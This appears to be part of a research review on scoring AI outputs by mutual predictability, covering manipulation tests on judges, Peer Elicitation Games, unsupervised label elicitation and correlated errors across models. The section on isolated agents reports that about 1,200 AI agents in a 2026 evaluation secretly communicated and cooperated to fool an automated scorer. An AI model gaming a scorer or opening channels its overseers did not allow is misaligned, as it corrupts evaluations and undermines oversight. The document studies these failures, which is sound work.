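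Ordinary mutual information, also called Shannon information, is very hard to measure from examples alone. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 pairs of long answers and no answer occurs twice. The sample would usually look the same whether the participants were choosing from an endless variety of answers or from only a few hundred thousand. Two answers from a list of M possibilities can share at most log₂ M bits, so a cautious evaluator can't claim more than the limit for the smaller list.

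Robertson and Koyejo extend a proof by McAllester and Stratos to show where this ceiling lies for different measures of information. With N pairs, and a 1-in-k allowance for unlucky samples in addition to the estimator's own error rate, the longest list that could pass for an endless one has M = 2kN² answers. The ceilings are then

Shannon information: log₂ M bits

total variation: 1 − 1/M, where the maximum is 1

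With k = 20 and 100 pairs, the ceiling for Shannon information is 18.6 bits. With 1,000 pairs, it rises only to 25.3 bits. An evaluator would need about 180 trillion pairs to confirm that two long texts share 100 bits. For total variation, the ceiling with 100 pairs is already within 0.000003 of the maximum, so it no longer matters.

The proof covers evaluators who know only which answers coincide and make no assumptions about how answers are distributed. A language model also uses the wording of the answers, so the limit doesn't apply to it directly, but its estimate is only as good as its probabilities. If a detailed summary and an adequate one are both easy to match to their article, total variation gives both a score close to 1, and the evaluator can't tell which is better.

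#### Results under manipulation

Robertson and Koyejo tested ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 responses to each item under different instructions, some to do the task faithfully and others to distort the content or make little effort. Comparing every response with every other in both directions takes 870 comparisons per item.

They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response. Guessing gives 0.5. The total variation score had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 on all the translations and summaries, but only 0.54 on peer reviews. A judge that saw a reference text had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 on the translations and summaries, and 0.48 on peer reviews.

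The manipulation test used summaries of posts from one Reddit forum, with the text changed in four ways that did not alter its meaning.

| Change to the text | Total variation | Shannon information | Lu and colleagues' score | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | – |
| Switch some letters between capitals and lower case | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
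| Change the formatting and add tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Add a fixed string of characters | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Insert markers at regular intervals | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The total variation score stayed above 0.70 throughout. Inserting markers brought the performance of the Shannon score and the judge with a reference close to chance. The judge without a reference never performed much better than chance.

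The critic and the judge were both GPT-4o-mini, so their comparison suggests that the question matters. Asking whether two texts share a source worked better here than asking which text was better. The comparison with Shannon information is harder to interpret because that score used probabilities from a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference could come from the model as well as the measure.

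The judge also did better in tests that used Llama 3.3 70B as both critic and judge. On both collections the researchers tried, a judge with a reference separated good-faith from problematic responses more clearly than the total variation score did. On one of them, a translation set with only 30 examples, measuring how similar two texts were also worked slightly better than the critic, although the margins of error overlap.

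All four manipulations slightly raised the average total variation score, even though they added nothing useful. The tags and markers came from the context, so, like the shared cues described earlier, they could make two responses to the same post easier to match. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a participant who deliberately exploits this, for instance by filling a summary with names and dates to make its source obvious. They acknowledge that such a summary could score higher but be less useful to readers.

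### A comparison of the scores in 2026

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates these methods into components to find out which ones matter. The components are the measure of information, the way of estimating it, the unit of text compared (tokens, single statements or whole texts) and the way of getting predictions from a language model. This let the researchers change the measure while keeping the predictions and the unit of text the same.

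The study tested the resulting scores on seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The scores were expected to fall when a text was damaged in any of six ways, such as cutting it to a tenth of its length or reversing its verdict. They were not expected to rise under six kinds of manipulation, which included hedging every claim and exaggerating every claim ("a reasonable approach" became "a groundbreaking contribution").

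Direct grading by a language model again agreed best with human ratings, but manipulating the text again raised the grades. Scores based on mutual information resisted manipulation much better, and a new one that compares texts statement by statement resisted it best. One design of this type modifies Robertson and Koyejo's score by splitting the reference text into single claims and asking a language model whether the text under evaluation supports each one. It then subtracts the text's support for claims taken from an unrelated reference. Generic praise supports both sets of claims about equally, so it scores low.

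The tests provide limited evidence about judging without an answer key, because five of the seven collections compare each text with a reference treated as ground truth. Only the other two compare it with another participant's text. The manipulation tests are also easier for a noisy score to pass, because a score passes if it doesn't rise by a statistically significant amount. The damage tests partly make up for this, because a noisy score is more likely to fail them.

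Xu and colleagues also work out how much an imperfect estimate weakens the guarantee. If the average score is always within ε of the true information, for the original text and any manipulated version, manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε. This requires the estimate to stay accurate even on text that someone has altered to distort it. They call this a strong condition, so they rely on experiments as well as the proof.

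### Peer Elicitation Games

Scores of this kind can also change what models say without retraining. Chen and colleagues' *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses a determinant-based score to do this. In its method, Peer Elicitation Games, several models called discriminators evaluate another model's answers. The discriminators use different base models, which should make their mistakes less alike.

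The discriminators play repeatedly and adjust how they report according to what they earn. *Regret* is the difference between what a discriminator has earned in total and what it would have earned with the best fixed truthful strategy. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It also proves that the strategies the discriminators actually use converge to a truthful equilibrium, which is a stronger result than convergence of their average over all rounds.

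Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues only compares equilibria, and in the candy game people failed to reach the honest one even when it paid best. A proof of convergence shows that models do reach it, at least if they follow the assumed learning rule. The determinant alone can't fully explain this convergence, since Kong's payment is the same if everyone reverses their answers. The discriminators' initial behaviour must matter too, because if most start by reporting what they believe, learning can reinforce this.

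The paper reports significant improvements in factual accuracy on several benchmarks. These gains depend on both truthful reporting and the discriminators' ability to catch mistakes in the answers.

### One model's labels for many questions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mutual predictability" in a different sense. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), aims to bring out what a model has already learned from reading text, without people having to label anything. A single model, rather than separate participants, labels a large set of examples, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, as true or false, and nobody is paid. The method searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others, and the researchers then train the model on those labels.

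ICM tries to maximise

U = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − number of inconsistencies

The sum runs over all the examples, and α sets how much predictability counts compared with consistency. Labels are easy to predict if they follow one concept that the model has learned. If the other examples label correct solutions "true" and incorrect ones "false", the model can infer what the labels mean and predict the label of the next solution, which it can't do if the labels are random.

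#### Why identical labels score well

Calling every example "true" also makes the labels easy to predict. Suppose there are 100 examples, half of them true, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 90% after seeing the others. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −10.5. If every label is "true", the model might use that pattern to give each one a probability of 99%. The sum then rises to −1.0, a much better score, even though the labels don't distinguish true examples from false ones.

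ICM uses consistency rules because its formula, unlike the mutual predictability score, doesn't subtract what the model would have predicted anyway. Under these rules, two different answers to the same maths problem or factual question can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't have the same label.

The rule for comparisons excludes both all-true and all-false labels. The rule for maths and factual questions, as Wen and colleagues state it, excludes only all-true labels, since a set of answers can all be false without contradiction. This seems to have caused little trouble in practice. Even without any consistency rule, identical labels were rare on the factual questions, and accuracy fell only moderately. On comparisons of chatbot answers, however, the method almost always produced identical labels without the rule.

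Consistency alone can't distinguish a set of labels from its exact reverse. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims such as "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", each paired with its opposite. Labelling both claims true and their opposites false would be consistent. The model predicts the reversed labels better because it has learned what "harmless" means, whereas Alice and Bob's yes-or-no answers gave Carol no such clue.

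#### The search for the best labels

With thousands of examples, there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds up a set step by step.

1. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best if it improves the score.
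4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T drops from 10 towards 0.01 as the search goes on.

The search uses simulated annealing, which accepts some bad changes early to help it escape from a poor set of labels. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

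#### Results against human labels

The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on labels from different sources. In three of the tasks, the ground truth is the benchmark's own labels. For comparisons of chatbot answers, it is a majority vote of four people, and the human labels used in training came from one person per example.

| Task | ICM's labels | Benchmark's labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
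|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

ICM came within about one percentage point of the benchmark's labels. On chatbot answers, it beat single human labels by a modest 2.5 points. People find the blog task difficult, and the annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues chose it to show that the method can draw out better-than-human ability.

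The ICM researchers found their results suspiciously good, so they removed the true labels from the data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code. They then tested labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and these produced worse results. They think this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, including where that understanding is mistaken.

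In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They used those labels to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, and then used the reward model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained the same way but with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another reward model, rather than people, gave the final scores, so the test shows that the two assistants were about equally good by that measure.

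#### Concepts the model does not expect

ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked Llama 70B which of two poems was better when only one contained the word "sun", and it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered, and labels based on an ordinary idea of good poetry would have been just as easy to predict.

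The poems show what happens when nothing leads the model to the right concept. The problem is harder when two familiar concepts compete. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Farquhar and colleagues that methods without labels often fail to find a model's knowledge, because many other prominent features also satisfy the consistency rules. They present mutual predictability as the solution, but labels that follow popular opinion could be both consistent and predictable. The result on common misconceptions is encouraging because popular belief and truth differ on many of those questions and ICM mostly found the correct answers, although researchers could confirm this only because the benchmark had an answer key. For training assistants, Wen and colleagues still want people to check that the model interprets the instructions as intended.

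## Shared errors and communication among models in use

Popular opinion can make wrong answers predictable, whether they come from one model or several. The mutual predictability score counts agreement as a sign of knowledge, so shared mistakes raise it. The proofs also assume that participants don't communicate. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models in use share many of their mistakes, and in July 2026 a large group of AI agents communicated when they were supposed to work alone.

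### What shared mistakes do to the score

Suppose two models each answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time and their average score is 0.096 bits, as it was for Alice and Bob. If instead 60% of each model's errors fall on questions where the other also errs, both are wrong on 12% of questions and both are right on 72%, so they agree 84% of the time and their average score is 0.366 bits. The score nearly quadruples, although neither model has become more accurate.

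The usual measure of this overlap is the *error correlation*. If two models have the same error rate p, and both are wrong on a share b of the questions, then

error correlation = (b − p²) / [p × (1 − p)]

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. In the example, it is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. The last column of the table shows how accurate the two models would seem to an evaluator who saw their score and assumed their errors were independent.

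| Share of each model's errors that the other shares | Error correlation | Agreement | Average score in bits | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0 | 68% | 0.096 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 76% | 0.205 | 86% |
| 60% | 0.50 | 84% | 0.366 | 91% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 92% | 0.598 | 96% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Theorem 1 doesn't require independent errors, so honesty is still the best strategy in every row. Shared errors strengthen the incentive to be honest, but they make the score a worse measure of accuracy. If only one model flips its answers, it loses 0.391 bits when errors are independent and 1.63 bits when 60% of them overlap.

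### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

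Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so unconnected models can make the same error more often than they would by choosing at random. In the circle puzzle, 134 of the 201 wrong answers were "3", so two students who both erred would have matched at least 44% of the time without any connection between them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. They measured shared errors among 38 models on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar, so some overlap remains after the correction, but much less than the raw rates suggest.

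These tests use questions with short answers, while the mutual predictability score also works on free text. The "Artificial Hivemind" study reported that models' open-ended answers are strikingly alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained under their stricter comparison. The mutual predictability score removes part of this effect because the expert sees the question before making either prediction.

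### More accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even after allowing for a shared developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

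Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. In the 60% example, CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

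The pattern holds for the newest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. At 92% accuracy, a correlation of 0.56 means that two judges share about 60% of their errors, as in the worked example, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. With a calibrated expert, this overlap would raise the average score from about 0.40 to 0.65 bits.

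Part of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key. When a label is wrong, accurate judges are all marked wrong for disagreeing with it. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges with otherwise independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show an error correlation of about 0.32. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among open-weight judges, but those judges make so many mistakes that a few bad labels have little effect.

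More accurate models make more similar errors, so shared errors often push a ranking in the same direction as accuracy. In the ranking experiment by Qiu and colleagues, errors shared by the two larger Llama models may have helped both outscore the smallest. A ranking that gets the usual order right could still underrate a model that is accurate in an unusual way. The tests with mixed model families don't show whether this happens, because they compared honest models with deceptive ones.

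### Where the shared errors come from

Common ancestry is the easiest cause of shared errors to identify. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a company with about 7. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them apparently built from the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. But ancestry is not always public. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

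*Distillation*, which trains one model on another's outputs, can pass on mistakes along with knowledge. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to keep distillation from distorting their results. But a developer can also train on another company's outputs, so this precaution doesn't fully rule out distillation, and the study doesn't measure how much it affected the results.

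Models may also err alike because they learn from much of the same text. To separate shared knowledge from other shared habits, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa already allows for a general preference for one letter, so these models must have reacted to the same features of the strings.

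The models appear to follow a shared visible cue, as Hanson feared, without communicating. If all four letters were equally common and mismatches were evenly spread, a kappa of 0.35 would give each model a score of about 0.23 bits per question. Although these questions have no correct answer, that score is more than twice what honest participants received in the yes-or-no example.

None of this fully explains the overlap among the most capable models, and Hossain and colleagues do not settle on a cause. When they trained three open-weight models further with a common form of reinforcement learning, the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

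### When agreement tracks truth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts error correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation]

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. The task was to judge how two sentences are related, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

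Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether combining answers improves on a single answer. They polled five open models 25 times each and tried majority voting, weighting by confidence and the "surprisingly popular" method. None helped consistently, although the sets of 35 to 100 questions were too small to rule out modest gains. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true. In the Maine example, a model with that skill could score higher by answering "Florida".

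*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how a majority vote can discard correct answers. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Agreement can still be useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing answers to reasoning problems by agreement across models can work better than using process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. For four of the five models tested in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), agreement with two large models from other families predicted correctness better than the model's self-consistency did. These methods work when models tend to give the same correct answer but different wrong ones. *LLMs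 as a Jury* calls the rate at which every model gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors. The mutual predictability score can't detect them either.

### Agents that should have been isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, missed a small part of the activity and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the rest, so the details are less certain than the scale.

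Much of the cooperation was meant to fool the evaluation's automated scorer. The incident shows that evaluators can't assume agents are isolated from one another, and that agents may use a communication channel to seek scores they don't deserve. It doesn't show that agents would or could game a predictability score, because the scorer didn't use peer prediction. METR also reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group. Theorem 1 doesn't cover such behaviour because it assumes self-interested participants.

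Communication can distort the score even without any intent to deceive. Models that discuss their answers and always settle on one benefit in the same way as Bob and Dan did when they used the same website. Discussion can also spread mistakes. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) finds that some small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, come to agree confidently on false claims when they discuss them in groups.

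### What a mix of model families can repair

Using several model families helps most when the alternative is many versions of one model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of judges and prompts. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Among the most capable models, those from different companies may be no more independent than those from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, and an average of 0.90 among several other frontier models. Independence therefore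 depends on the models and the task, and an evaluator can't infer it from who developed the models.

Mixing strong and weak models helped more in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The errors of frontier and smaller judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five smaller judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. This benefit doesn't fully carry over to the mutual predictability score. With those accuracies and correlations, a frontier judge would earn about 0.65 bits from another frontier judge but only 0.07 from a smaller one, whose choices are less predictable. The frontier judges' shared mistakes would still dominate their totals. An evaluator could use only the smaller models as targets, but the differences between sources would then be small, and measuring them would take many more questions.

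Combining model families cannot correct a mistake that all of them make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

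### What to measure before trusting a ranking

An evaluator can't calculate error correlation without knowing which answers are wrong, so some questions need verified answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set. It should show each model's accuracy, how far each pair's errors overlap, and how often all the models fail together. Chen proves that pairwise correlations alone cannot determine this last rate. A small set can also miss rare joint failures. If at least one model answers each of 100 questions correctly, the true rate of joint failure could still be about 3%.

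Tieman and Markou estimate how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, which requires no answer key. If the models use similar patterns, the combined file is smaller. They subtract the effect of how often each character occurs, which leaves the effect of the order of the characters. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing about shared errors, so choosing models whose answers seem to express different ideas is not a reliable way to get independent errors.

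For a more direct test, an evaluator could run the whole scoring procedure on meaningless questions, such as the random strings, where any average score above zero must come from shared habits or communication. With multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options shows whether agreement depends on a shared preference for a letter. To check for communication, the evaluator could rerun the same participants at different times and on separate systems and see whether their scores fall. The evaluator could also recalculate the ranking without comparisons between models from the same family, or between pairs whose errors overlap heavily on the trusted set. If the order changes, the original ranking depended partly on which models resembled each other.
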